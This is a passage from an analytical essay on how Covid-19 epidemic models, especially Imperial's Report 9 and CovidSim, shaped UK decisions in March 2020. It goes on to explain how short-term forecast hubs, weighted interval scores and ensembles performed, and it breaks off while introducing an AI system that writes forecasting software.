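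Misjudging the growth rate by 0.007 a day produces an error of 21.7% after four weeks. If the misjudgement persisted for twelve weeks, the error would be about 80%. A government could supply its own plans for the next month, as the French test did, but not for the next twelve weeks, because its orders in the third month will depend on how many people are in hospital in the second.

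## The documentary record of how models shaped Covid-19 decisions

On 12 March 2020 the British government asked people with a new cough or a fever to stay at home for a week. Eleven days later it ordered almost everyone to stay at home. Minutes, emails and evidence to a public inquiry now show, nearly day by day, what modellers told officials in between. These documents are good evidence of what the government knew but weaker evidence of why it acted, because ministers were getting bad news from several sources at once.

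### From modelling groups to ministers

University teams, especially those at Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), did most of the modelling. SPI-M-O, the emergency arm of a standing committee of modellers called SPI-M, compared their results and wrote a consensus statement. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a panel the government assembles for each crisis, considered the statement alongside medical and behavioural evidence. SAGE's chairs, the chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance and the chief medical officer for England, Chris Whitty, then briefed the prime minister, Boris Johnson.

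SAGE's advisers learned little about how the government used their advice. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decision-making, records that Vallance and Whitty deliberately kept government discussions from SAGE to protect its independence. One adviser said that SAGE's advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". Another could only guess which decisions it had affected. If the advisers did not know, their papers and minutes cannot show which decisions the advice affected.

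John Edmunds of LSHTM told the Inquiry that SPI-M-O was slow to examine lockdowns in detail because he could not tell whether such radical measures were politically acceptable.

### Planning for a slower epidemic

Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, described these weeks in a written statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). On 25 February he brought SAGE simulations of several measures in combination. The strongest combinations might suppress the epidemic, but only while they remained in place. Whitty's first concern was that a postponed wave would hit hospitals in winter. For the next two weeks SAGE therefore asked for ways to flatten the curve without causing a second peak, so a policy preference determined what the modellers studied.

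It also determined their advice on timing. A government that wants suppression should act as early as it can, but one that wants a single, lower wave should wait, because measures that start too early leave too many people susceptible when they end. Ferguson says that SAGE assumed the second aim in all its discussions of timing before 13 March. The plan also required fine control over the epidemic, and the BBC reports that Vallance later admitted scientists had been "wrong" to think they could apply measures so precisely.

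According to the journalists Grey and MacAskill, a SPI-M report of 2 March had already warned officials of more than 500,000 deaths. The next day SAGE discussed work from Imperial and LSHTM, which had each modelled the planned measures and reached similar results. An accompanying summary said that in the reasonable worst case, demand for hospital beds would greatly exceed supply however well the measures worked. SAGE's minutes described that case as probably too pessimistic about both infections and fatality, but Ferguson disagreed about fatality and thought that 1% of infected people might well die.

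On 10 March, six days before Report 9 was published, its lead author, Neil Ferguson, asked Downing Street officials whether they knew what 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. He was not campaigning for suppression at that point. That evening he emailed one of the officials, Ben Warner, that the current plan was rational if ministers understood and accepted those numbers, but that the worst outcome would be to adopt it and then abandon it mid-crisis. He also warned that the cure could be worse than the disease.

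Channel 4 News' *UK government was advised to have lockdown two weeks earlier* (2020) revealed a paper dated 9 March in which Steven Riley, Neil Ferguson's colleague at Imperial, urged the government to abandon mitigation in favour of measures such as lockdown. Riley expected frightened people to cut their contacts once hospitals failed, even without a lockdown, which would stretch the epidemic to as much as 18 months and leave between 400,000 and 1.7 million dead. Ferguson thought past epidemics did not support the prediction of such a long one.

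SAGE's mood changed on 13 March, ten days after modelling had projected that hospitals would be overloaded. Ferguson asked the representatives of NHS England, which runs the English health service, whether hospitals could cope under any of the mitigation scenarios, even with extra beds. They said no, which he had never heard them say at a SAGE meeting before. David Halpern, who ran the government's Behavioural Insights Team, told the Inquiry that the "penny dropped" at this meeting, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *No 10 adviser penned graphic note on UK's readiness for Covid* (2023).

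### Report 9

Public pressure to publish the modelling was growing, and the Imperial team wrote up its results between 12 and 16 March. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), soon known as Report 9, compared suppression with mitigation, its term for flattening the curve while protecting the old.

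The report used CovidSim, an agent-based model the team had adapted from an influenza model. CovidSim places simulated people across a map of Britain according to population density and gives them households, schools and workplaces of realistic size. About a third of transmission occurs at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in chance encounters elsewhere, which are more likely between people who live near each other.

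Ferguson and colleagues set R0 at 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and tested values from 2.0 to 2.6. They assumed an average of 6.5 days between one infection and the next. They estimated that 4.4% of infected people would need a hospital bed, 30% of those would need critical care, and 0.9% of all infected people would die.

Modellers also had to assume how well each measure would work, and the simulation calculated the consequences of these assumptions without testing them. According to the paper of 25 February, there were no reliable estimates even for influenza, except for school closure. Ferguson's statement describes how he arrived at one value for a paper of 3 March. He estimated that pubs, restaurants, sports grounds and similar venues accounted for 5.3% of the hours people spend outside home, school and work. He assumed that an hour there was three times as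 risky as other such hours, so closing the venues would cut transmission outside home, school and work by 16%. Such transmission is only a third of the total, so the overall cut would be about 5%. The time-use figures came from a very rapid search of which he kept no record, and the factor of three was his own judgement, although a later official analysis gave the 16% some support. Report 9 likewise predicted that stopping mass gatherings would have little effect.

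The model predicted that, with no control measures and no change in behaviour, 81% of people would catch the virus, and about 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. The report called this scenario unlikely. Very little of CovidSim's detail is needed to produce figures of this size. If 81% of Great Britain's roughly 65 million people caught the virus and 0.9% of those infected died, there would be about 470,000 deaths. Ferguson told the Inquiry that a simple compartmental model, which his team used for a later report, gave almost identical results for Britain.

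The detail mattered more for comparing measures. The table gives the British results for an R0 of 2.4. With emergency expansion, Britain had about 5,000 critical care beds.

| Strategy | Deaths | Peak critical care demand | How long measures last |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 510,000 | 180,000 beds | – |
| Mitigation: sick people isolate, their households quarantine, over-70s keep their distance | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity | 3 months (4 for over-70s) |
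| Suppression: isolation, quarantine, everyone keeps their distance | 85,000–98,000 | 9,700–11,000 beds | Distancing on for 68–87% of two years |
| Suppression: the same, with schools and universities closed | 8,700–39,000 | 1,200–4,900 beds | Distancing on for 71–78% of two years |

The ranges in the suppression rows come from varying the number of weekly critical care cases that triggers government action. In these simulations, the government starts distancing and any school closures when cases pass this threshold and lifts them when cases fall to a quarter of it. Only the strictest package kept demand within capacity at every threshold tested.

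In the report's mitigation results, adding school closures to the best three-month package cut deaths by only about 30%, instead of 49%. The closures prevented so many infections during the three months that a larger second wave followed. By the report's figures, this would mean about 100,000 more deaths, but only if no vaccine arrived before the second wave.

Ferguson and colleagues called suppression "the only viable strategy at the current time" because no other strategy protected the hospitals. They warned that it might have to last 18 months or more, until a vaccine was available, and that nobody knew whether a population could sustain it. They left economic and ethical costs out of the analysis.

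### What changed that week

Report 9 came out at 5 p.m. on 16 March. The same day, SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on behavioural and social interventions* (2020) concluded that the mitigation package was very unlikely to keep critical care from being overwhelmed, and that general distancing combined with school closures would probably control the epidemic. SAGE advised introducing stricter measures rapidly. Johnson asked everyone to avoid non-essential contact, and the White House asked Americans to avoid groups of more than ten. On 18 March the UK government announced that English schools would close, and on 20 March it ordered pubs and restaurants to shut. The stay-at-home order followed on 23 March.

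The press quickly connected these events. Links Medicus' *Impact of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions to Reduce COVID19 Mortality and Healthcare Demand* (2020), a digest of medical news, lists a CNN headline from that week in which American and British strategies "shifted following" the report. The headline is right about the order of events, but Ferguson says the British government had in essence made its decision on 15 March, the day before publication. If so, the published report cannot have caused that decision. The model still could have, because on 14 March his team had sent Vallance slides comparing mitigation with suppression, and Ferguson believes senior ministers saw them the next morning.

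Other influences are just as well documented. NHS England had said that it could not cope. The first data from intensive care units suggested that the epidemic was much further along than previously estimated. Italy was already locked down, and most of Europe was closing its schools. Vallance gave the House of Commons science committee another explanation in July 2020: SAGE's advice had changed in mid-March because the doubling time turned out to be three days instead of six or seven. In two weeks, an epidemic grows about fivefold at the slower rate and 25-fold at the faster one. On this account, an estimate of the epidemic's current growth, in effect a nowcast, influenced the advice more than any scenario did. But Ferguson's chronology places SPI-M-O's estimate of three to five days in a statement of 20 March, after the advice had changed, and participants' memories are not a reliable guide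 to the order of events.

The report's link to the order of 23 March is weaker still. Report 9 did not model a lockdown, and its strictest package, which left most people going to work, resembled what Johnson announced between 16 and 20 March. DHSC and SAGE's *SAGE discussion on London lockdown, 18 March 2020* (2020) shows that the Cabinet Office asked for scientific advice on tightening the rules as far as "lockdown", so officials were considering one within two days of the report. By 23 March SAGE had concluded that the epidemic was growing faster than expected and that existing measures might not be enough, especially in London.

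Britain would probably have imposed strict measures without Report 9, since its neighbours did. The models' most plausible effect was to make the mitigation plan indefensible once the health service confirmed it could not absorb the patients. That may have brought the strict measures forward, but the minutes do not show by how many days.

### Why nobody can check the 510,000

Britain's actual death toll was far lower than the no-action projection, which assumed that nobody would change their behaviour. The gap does not prove that the model was wrong, as critics have claimed, or that lockdown worked, as defenders have claimed. Precautions that saved hundreds of thousands of lives could have produced it, but so could a projection that was far too high.

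Researchers can check some of the inputs. Ferguson's statement compares several of them with later British estimates.

| Input | Report 9 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Infected people who die | 0.9% | About 1% |
| R0 | 2.4 (tested 2.0–2.6) | 2.8–3 |
| Infected people who need hospital | 4.4% | About 3% |
| Susceptibility of children under 14 | Same as adults | Lower |

Ferguson had an obvious interest in the comparison, but not all of it favours him. The hospital figure was too high, and the assumed stay in intensive care was too long. The fatality ratio, which matters most for the estimate of 510,000 deaths, held up well. The assumed R0 was too low, but this hardly affects the estimate because most people catch the virus at either value.

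Report 9 had good inputs, but it left out the extra deaths that would follow if hospitals collapsed, which made its projected death toll too low. It also included no variation in how easily people catch the disease. By the formula in the previous section, moderate variation (c = 1) would cut total infections by about a third, and deaths to about 340,000. The case against mitigation was much more robust than the projected death toll, because even at a third of the assumed severity, the best mitigation package would leave hospital demand at more than two and a half times capacity.

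Bulgaria, which had largely lifted its restrictions by the autumn of 2020, offers a rough comparison. According to Ferguson, excess deaths there reached 0.25% of the population in November and December, and another 0.2% between March and May 2021. The no-action projection for Britain was almost 0.8%. So a European country could suffer deaths on something approaching this scale even when people could see the danger and react to it. Bulgaria's health system is too different from Britain's to support further conclusions.

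### The dispute over the code

Imperial did not publish CovidSim's code with the report. When a tidied version appeared in the spring of 2020, programmers attacked it as old, badly documented and unreliable, partly because two runs with the same settings could give different results. Some said the government had shut the country down because of a software error.

Outsiders could test that claim by running the program. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides the files needed to regenerate the report's main British tables, with a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme in which an independent researcher reruns published code. Stephen Eglen of the University of Cambridge reran the code and got results close to the published ones. This rules out the charge that a bug had produced the conclusions by accident in a single run. It does not show that the assumptions were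 right, since a program with bad inputs will give the same bad results when rerun. The agreement with LSHTM's separate compartmental model is better evidence that coding errors did not produce the main finding.

A more serious criticism concerned uncertainty. *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, published in 2021 by Wouter Edeling and colleagues, found that 19 of the model's 940 parameters strongly affected its output, and that the model could amplify uncertainty about them by up to 300%. Report 9 had varied only a few inputs, yet its projected deaths under the strictest package ranged from 5,600 to 48,000, depending on R0 and when the government acted. Ferguson concedes that with more time the team would have tested more assumptions, especially about distancing and household quarantine. The suppression figures are best treated as rough illustrations,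 but the projected overload under mitigation was so large that the conclusion could hold despite considerable error.

Ken Rice and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh reran CovidSim with the information available in March 2020. Their 2020 paper, *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, reports that the model would have matched the later course of the first wave well with an R0 of about 3.5. This is only weak evidence for the model, because they chose the value in hindsight and it lies well outside the range that Report 9 tested. They also confirmed that closing schools could increase total deaths, a result that Report 9's summary had not mentioned. But vaccines arrived within a year, so postponing an infection often prevented a death.

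### Other governments

In Britain, rival university teams argued their way to a joint statement, but other countries organised their modelling differently. *Reflections On Epidemiological Modeling To Inform Policy During The COVID-19 Pandemic*, by Jit, Ainslie and colleagues, compares seven Western European countries. In the Netherlands, the national public health institute, RIVM, led the modelling itself. A national institute works close to the data and to the officials who need answers, while a committee of rivals is more likely to catch one team's mistakes. Jit and colleagues do not say which arrangement produced better decisions, and they call for a study comparing the two.

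They do report that many models were "decisive" at key moments, such as the arrival of new variants. Most of those reporting this were modellers advising the governments concerned, so the account gives mainly the modellers' side. They also say that where modellers had no direct contact with policymakers, it was sometimes unclear how anyone had used the results. Modellers in these countries rarely recommended a policy outright, which makes Report 9's call for suppression unusual.

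Jit and colleagues suggest judging a scenario model by whether its intended audience found it useful. This is a reasonable but limited test, since usefulness is poor evidence that a model improved a decision. A minister may find a model useful because it supports a decision already taken.

The smaller governments within the United Kingdom had less modelling to draw on. Hallett found that Wales began by taking about 5% of British estimates, roughly its share of the population. Scotland scaled down an Imperial model, which its chief statistician considered good enough for the first lockdown and for planning hospital capacity. By May 2020 it had a model that ran on Scottish data alone. Northern Ireland had no modelling group until the end of March. All three entered lockdown at the same time as England, so local modelling cannot have been essential to that decision. It became more important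 later, when their rules diverged.

### What participants said afterwards

*The future of pandemic modeling in support of decision making* draws on 85 interviews in 14 countries with people who built or used Covid-19 models. The researchers, themselves epidemic modellers, asked about the main challenges and lessons and whether the world was better prepared for the next pandemic, and only 43% of interviewees said it was.

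Interviewees mentioned data problems most often, with 35% raising them. Officials who made local decisions complained that statewide forecasts were of little use in states as varied as California or New Mexico. Many interviewees found scenarios more helpful than forecasts, and one compared early forecasting to crystal-ball gazing. Another argued that modellers should sometimes refuse to answer. A government that asks when cases will peak, for example, may plan to lift its measures just afterwards, wrongly assuming that there will be only one peak.

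Only 15 of the 85 interviewees were decision makers, and 44 worked at universities or research institutes. The researchers started with their own contacts and asked them to suggest others. Everyone they included had worked with models during the response, so an official who had ignored the models was unlikely to be interviewed. The study is therefore good evidence of what frustrated the people involved, but weak evidence of how often models changed a decision.

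### The Inquiry on the advice and the missing economics

Overall, Hallett judged that SAGE gave high-quality advice and needs no fundamental change. It met 105 times in two years and drew on more than 350 scientists. According to NEN's *COVID verdict*, she also concluded that all four governments had "clear and compelling advice" to impose the March lockdown. A critic in UnHerd (2025) objected that this advice came from Imperial's models, but the critic overlooks LSHTM's results, the health service's answer and the intensive care data. The objection applies more strongly to the Inquiry's estimate of the lives an earlier lockdown would have saved, which also rests on modelling.

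Her criticisms concern how the advice was assembled and used. Vallance and Whitty drew up the first list of SAGE experts without a systematic search, and Vallance acknowledged a tendency to pick people who were already known. Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, said that the Imperial and LSHTM groups dominated SPI-M-O and that the advice was less robust as a result. The two groups did check each other's calculations, but Ferguson said in his statement that no SPI-M-O model before 23 March explicitly represented care homes or infection within hospitals, for lack of data and time. Agreement between the models therefore gave little reassurance about how the virus would spread in those settings.

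SAGE's minutes also recorded a single agreed view and omitted dissent. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, thought this steered ministers towards too few options. Hallett nevertheless supports the consensus method, because ministers would otherwise have had to choose which expert to believe. Reaching consensus took at most two days, which she considers worthwhile. In March 2020, infections were doubling every three or four days, so they grew by about 40 to 60% in two days. For future emergencies, she wants minutes to record how confident the group is and explain the main uncertainties.

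Ministers often misunderstood the modelling they received. Vallance wrote in his diary in July 2020 that Johnson struggled with the whole idea of doubling times. More damagingly, ministers treated scenarios as forecasts. In the autumn of 2020, the government used draft worst-case scenarios to help justify a second lockdown, and modellers took the blame when events did not match them. At 15 of 30 press conferences in the first month, ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science". In Hallett's view, this hid their own responsibility for the choices. In its March 2026 response, the UK Government accepted that there had been a failure to turn scientific advice into coherent policy.

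The largest gap was in economic analysis. SAGE and SPI-M-O had no remit to consider the economic costs of control measures, and the government set up no equivalent body for economists. It relied on the Treasury, which had no model of how a pandemic would affect the economy. Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, said that it did not estimate the jobs or output that would be lost with a lockdown or without one. In a September 2020 briefing, the Treasury called a proposed short lockdown "catastrophic" for the economy but did not analyse the economic effects of letting infections rise instead. A month later Johnson was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis".

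The Treasury argued in its defence that the uncertainties were too great, particularly about how people would behave and what would have happened without restrictions. Epidemic modellers faced the same two problems but still published estimates. Some of these were poor, but other scientists could criticise them and ministers could ask what they were based on. A rough estimate of lost output could have been scrutinised in the same way. Producing one would also have required separating the output lost because of the government's orders from the output lost because people stayed at home out of fear, which no lockdown decision could have prevented.

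Hallett wants the Treasury to model such alternatives from the start of the next pandemic, and favours work towards a single model that combines infections, health and the economy. Lombardelli considered such a model unworkable. Warner, the Downing Street adviser who had received Ferguson's email, told the Inquiry that governments should prepare by developing people and institutions that can do the analysis, rather than by building the models in advance.

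## Short-term forecasts scored against outcomes

Nobody could judge Report 9 right or wrong, because its assumptions never held. Forecasts of next week's hospital admissions are easier to judge because hospitals report the actual number a week or two later. Forecasters have published many millions of these predictions since 2020, and the predictions are the most direct evidence of how well epidemic models predict. The better models beat a naive guess for a few weeks ahead. They do worst when an epidemic speeds up or changes direction, which is when hospitals most need warning.

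### How a forecast hub works

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run an influenza forecasting contest, now called FluSight, almost every winter since 2013–14. In 2017 the agency made influenza forecasts part of its normal operations, including its briefings to senior officials (Rosenfeld and Tibshirani, 2021, *Epidemic tracking and forecasting*). Academic forecasters set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub along the same lines in April 2020, and CDC's forecasting centre now coordinates it (CDC, *CFA's Insights for Respiratory Virus Season*). European and Australasian groups run similar hubs.

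A hub fixes the question, the deadline and the file format, but teams can use any method, including equations, simulations, statistical formulas and, in a few cases, human judgement. Every week each team uploads a table with one row for each combination of place, week ahead and probability level. *modelimportance* (2026), a paper about software that measures what each model adds to an ensemble, reproduces some FluSight rows from 19 November 2022. For Massachusetts three weeks later, the baseline model's median forecast was 51 influenza admissions, one team's was 43 and another's was 159.

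The hub publishes the forecasts, combines them into an ensemble and scores everything once the counts are reported. Its main safeguard is that it stores each file with its submission date, so a team cannot revise a forecast after the event or leave out a week when it forecast poorly.

### The weighted interval score

A hub forecast usually consists of a median and a set of intervals, such as a 50% interval and a 95% interval. The weighted interval score (WIS) turns all of these into one penalty. Let y be the observed number, m the median, and l and u the lower and upper ends of an interval. Let α be the share of outcomes that should fall outside that interval, which is 0.2 for an 80% interval. With K intervals,

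```
WIS = [ ½·|y − m| + Σ ( (α/2)·(u − l) + miss ) ] / (K + ½)
```

where the sum runs over the intervals and "miss" is the distance from y to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if y lies inside it. The formula penalises a median that is far off, intervals that are wide, and outcomes that fall outside the intervals.

Suppose a hospital admits 150 patients. A forecaster had given a median of 100 and an 80% interval of 70 to 140, and the baseline model had given a median of 90 and an interval of 60 to 120.

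| | Forecast | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Half the error of the median | 25 | 30 |
| Width of the interval × 0.1 | 7 | 6 |
| Distance outside the interval | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 42 | 66 |
| WIS (total ÷ 1.5) | 28 | 44 |

The ratio of the two scores, 28/44 or 0.64, is the relative WIS. A value below 1 means that the forecast beat the baseline.

Forecasters cannot improve their expected score by exaggerating or hiding their uncertainty. Raising the upper end of an 80% interval by one patient adds 0.1 to the total, and subtracts one point whenever the outcome lies above the interval. The change therefore improves the expected score only if the chance of such an outcome is more than 10%, which is the chance that an honest 80% interval leaves above its upper end. If a forecaster gives a single number with no uncertainty, the WIS is the size of the error.

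Because the score is measured in patients, a 10% error in California counts for far more than a 10% error in Vermont, and an average over all states mostly reflects the large ones. Some evaluators take logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring so that proportional errors count equally.

Evaluators also report coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside an interval. Coverage is easy to understand, but a forecaster can raise it simply by widening the intervals, so it should be reported with a score such as the WIS.

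FluSight's baseline assumes that admissions will stay at the latest week's level. This simple forecast is hard to improve on in a quiet month, but it should be easy to beat in a growing epidemic. If admissions rise by 30% a week, the baseline will be 23% too low after one week and 65% too low after four. A model that can't beat it over a whole season has either missed the waves or predicted changes in the quiet weeks that didn't happen.

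The baseline can outperform other models when data are sparse. In *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States*, MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues (2026) scored five models that estimated each variant's share of infections in each state during the winter of 2024–25. The baseline pooled genetic sequences from the whole country. Most of the models did about as well as the baseline or slightly worse, because many states sequence too few samples to reveal a local pattern.

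### The IHME model in spring 2020

The most prominent early forecasts in the United States appeared before any COVID-19 forecast hub existed. On 26 March 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) predicted about 81,000 American deaths over the next four months, with a 95% interval of 38,000 to 162,000. White House officials cited the model in the following days.

The first version of the IHME model fitted a bell-shaped curve to daily deaths in each state. A bell curve falls as fast as it rises, but American deaths fell much more slowly than they rose. By 8 April the central estimate of deaths through early August had dropped to about 60,000. Actual deaths passed that number before the end of April. In early May IHME added a model of transmission, and the estimate jumped from about 72,000 to about 134,000. The count in early August was around 155,000, which was within the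 much-criticised first interval.

The forecasts for individual states were worse than that national interval suggests. In a 2020 paper, *Learning as we go*, Marchant, Samia and colleagues compared each release of the model with the deaths that states then reported. For the first release, the next day's deaths fell outside the 95% interval in as many as 70% of cases, instead of the expected 5%. The forecasts were no more accurate for the next day than for several days ahead. The intervals in later releases contained more of the reported outcomes, but mainly because IHME had widened them, and the central estimates did not improve.

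A next-day test is harsh because offices close at weekends and clear backlogs afterwards, which makes daily death counts erratic, but a forecaster who publishes a 95% interval for the next day's reported deaths has to allow for that. The first IHME version's failure is strong evidence against that model but weak evidence against epidemic models in general, because it did not represent transmission.

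Forecasts of deaths looked better by the autumn. A team that included IHME researchers compared seven global models in a 2021 paper, *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*. For models released in October 2020, the typical error six weeks ahead was 7 to 13%. These errors were for cumulative deaths, which are easier to forecast because the total includes deaths that have already happened. If those make up four-fifths of the final total, a 10% error in the total is a 50% error in the deaths still to come. The team also found that the typical error in the date of a peak grew from 8 days for forecasts made one week ahead to 29 days for those made eight weeks ahead.

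### Deaths were easier to forecast than cases

The US hub allowed a much larger comparison. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer and colleagues, 2022) scored weekly forecasts of American deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. More than 90 groups had contributed to the hub, and 27 models had regular enough submissions to be compared. About two-thirds of these models were more accurate than the baseline. The ensemble was the most consistently accurate, although individual models often beat it in a particular state and week.

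Forecasts became less accurate further into the future. For the teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead, the error was three to five times as large as for one week ahead.

Sherratt and colleagues reached similar conclusions for Europe in a 2023 paper, *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*. They collected forecasts for 32 countries over the 52 weeks from March 2021. The ensemble scored better than 91% of the participating models' forecasts of deaths and 83% of their forecasts of cases. Its death forecasts were almost as good four weeks ahead as one week ahead, but its case forecasts got worse with each extra week.

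Covid-19 deaths are easier to forecast than cases because most people who will die of the disease in the next two or three weeks have already caught it, and many of them are already in the case counts. A case forecast three weeks ahead depends on infections that have not yet happened, and therefore on how people will behave in the meantime.

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez et al., 2024) scored about 9.7 million predictions of weekly cases, one to four weeks ahead, which 24 teams had submitted between August 2020 and December 2021. It sorted the weeks by the effective reproduction number to separate periods of growth, decline and stability. Most models beat the baseline overall, and ensembles did better than other approaches. But during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes.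 They should have missed only 5%, so they missed more than ten times as often as expected.

Cases rise before admissions and deaths do, so an accurate case forecast would give hospitals the longest warning. But Lopez and colleagues concluded that even the most accurate case forecasts were unreliable in key phases of the pandemic, and they advised officials to consult a broad set of indicators. Death forecasts can be accurate because the infections that lead to those deaths have already happened. Such forecasts are still useful for staffing wards and mortuaries, but they come too late to inform decisions about preventing those infections.

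Part of the error came from the counts. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani, who lead a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, describe how backlogs and corrections produced huge artificial spikes and drops in public reports during the pandemic. They add that "hospitalizations" could mean either new admissions or occupied beds, and that nobody could convert one into the other because hospitals rarely reported discharges. Better records would help forecasters see where an epidemic is now, but not what people will do next, and Rosenfeld and Tibshirani acknowledge that behaviour had played little or no role in a decade of official forecasting exercises.

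### Why ensembles are dependable and still miss turns

Averaging forecasts in an ensemble reduces error when the models err in different directions. Suppose one model predicts 60 hospital admissions, another predicts 140, and the hospital admits 110 patients. The models are off by 50 and 30, but their average prediction of 100 is off by only 10. If the models had instead predicted 60 and 80, both would have been too low, and their average prediction of 70 would have been off by 40, the same as their average error. In general, if a hub averages the medians and the ends of the intervals, the WIS of the result is never worse than the average WIS of its members.

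That guarantee is valuable because nobody knows in advance which model will do best. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that the performance of individual models varied from season to season and that no type of model was consistently best. Statistical models did better than mechanistic and machine-learning models in the earlier seasons, when they forecast doctor visits, but not in the more recent seasons, when they forecast hospital admissions. A health department that uses the ensemble avoids the risk of relying on last winter's best model.

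Most hubs now take the median of the submitted forecasts instead of the mean, which keeps one faulty model from ruining the result. If five models predict 90, 100, 105, 110 and 900 admissions, the mean is 261 and the median is 105. Sherratt and colleagues tested several ways of building the European ensemble, including giving more weight to models with a good record, and found that using the median mattered more than any system of weights.

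The same features make an ensemble slow to reflect a change in trend. Most teams fit their models to the same recent counts, so when the trend breaks, their errors are all in the same direction and do not cancel. If one team does predict the change, its forecast is an outlier and has little effect on the median. Averaging also flattens peaks. Suppose two models both predict a peak of 1,000 admissions, but in different weeks, and each predicts 600 for the other's peak week. The average is 800 in both weeks, even though both models predict the same peak height.

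FluSight's latest results fit this pattern. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) covers forecasts of influenza admissions nationally, in all 50 states and in Washington, DC. Of the 53 models that 34 teams entered, 39 had enough forecasts to be ranked. The ensemble ranked seventh and was one of only 12 models that consistently beat the baseline in every jurisdiction.

Admissions began to rise in mid-November 2025 and peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending 27 December. The ensemble's 50% and 95% intervals missed both the increase in late December and the fall in mid-January. While the season was under way, CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) warned that ensembles might not reliably predict rapid changes and that accuracy had already suffered that winter. The warning applied to the weeks when a hospital manager would have had most reason to consult the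 forecasts.

The ensemble usually places higher than seventh. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) ranked it second in the first season and fifth in the second. In 2021–22, 6 of 23 models beat the baseline, and in 2022–23, 12 of 18 did. The fall from second place to seventh does not mean that the ensemble got worse, because a ranking depends on who enters, and a field of 39 offers more chances for a few models to finish ahead, some of them by luck.

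*Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle et al., 2026) evaluated eight models' real-time forecasts of visits to general practitioners and hospital admissions with severe respiratory infections. Over the season, the prediction intervals contained the observed values about as often as they should have, and most models beat simple benchmarks. But many models predicted curves that were too flat and turned too soon. For hospital admissions, they predicted that the decline would start in late January, but it started in mid-February. The ensemble was among the best performers but, unlike ensembles in earlier projects, did not consistently beat the individual models. With only eight models, there were fewer independent errors to cancel out.

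### Did forecasting fail?

By the summer of 2020, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner thought it was clear that forecasts of the pandemic had failed. Their paper, *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, which the *International Journal of Forecasting* published with replies, lists a dozen causes, including poor data, wrong assumptions, results that swung widely with small changes in the inputs, a lack of transparency, groupthink and selective reporting. Cripps and Tanner had also helped evaluate the IHME model, and that evaluation is among the paper's best evidence.

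Georgia began to lift its restrictions in late April 2020. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital had predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of reopening, but Ioannidis and colleagues put the actual number at 896. They argue that leaders imposed very costly measures based on such forecasts without examining the harms of those measures as carefully.

The critique counts scenario projections as failed forecasts. The Georgia figure came from a simulator that calculated the consequences of a chosen policy, and it would have been accurate only if people had resumed their old habits. Ioannidis published a conditional estimate of his own in March 2020, writing that about 10,000 Americans would die if 1% of the population caught the virus and 0.3% of those people died. It would be unfair to call either figure a failed forecast. Still, the Georgia assumption was a poor one, and it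 is fair to ask why the modelers chose it.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo replied in the same journal with *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables*. They agree that single-number forecasts of a pandemic's toll are close to worthless, but draw the opposite conclusion, that a government should act early against a disease that multiplies, without waiting for an accurate forecast. The sizes of past pandemics have a "fat-tailed" distribution, which means that a few enormous events account for most of the deaths. The average outcome is therefore of little use, and a long record of forecasts that proved too high is not reassuring, because one extreme event can outweigh all of them.

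Ioannidis and colleagues object that the measures can also do extreme damage, so a policy of avoiding the worst case has to consider the worst cases of both the epidemic and the measures. Forecast scores cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides assume that a government cannot predict the epidemic and disagree about how it should act given that.

That premise is too strong for forecasts a few weeks ahead. The hub evaluations, most of which appeared after the exchange, show that ensembles forecast deaths usefully up to a month ahead in dozens of countries and every American state. The hubs also adopted remedies that Ioannidis and colleagues recommended, publishing full ranges of outcomes and repeatedly checking models against results. They store every submission, which makes selective reporting much harder. But the poor coverage of case forecasts in growing waves supports the critics,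 and it comes from the well-organised period of 2020 and 2021, when the excuses of the first spring no longer applied. "Failed" is a fair description of forecasts of when a wave would take off and how high it would go, but not of forecasts of next week's deaths.

### Machine learning and AI-written models

Several groups reported in 2025 and 2026 that artificial intelligence models had outperformed the CDC ensembles. Most of the comparisons were retrospective, meaning that researchers ran a new model on a past season and compared its results with forecasts others had made at the time. Such comparisons can be very misleading, as one prominent case shows.

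*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün et al., 2025) describes ERA, a Google system. A language model writes a forecasting program, the system scores it on past data, and a search procedure selects promising versions for further rewriting. ERA's forecasts of American Covid-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season had an average WIS of 25.9, an 11% improvement on the CDC ensemble's 29.1.

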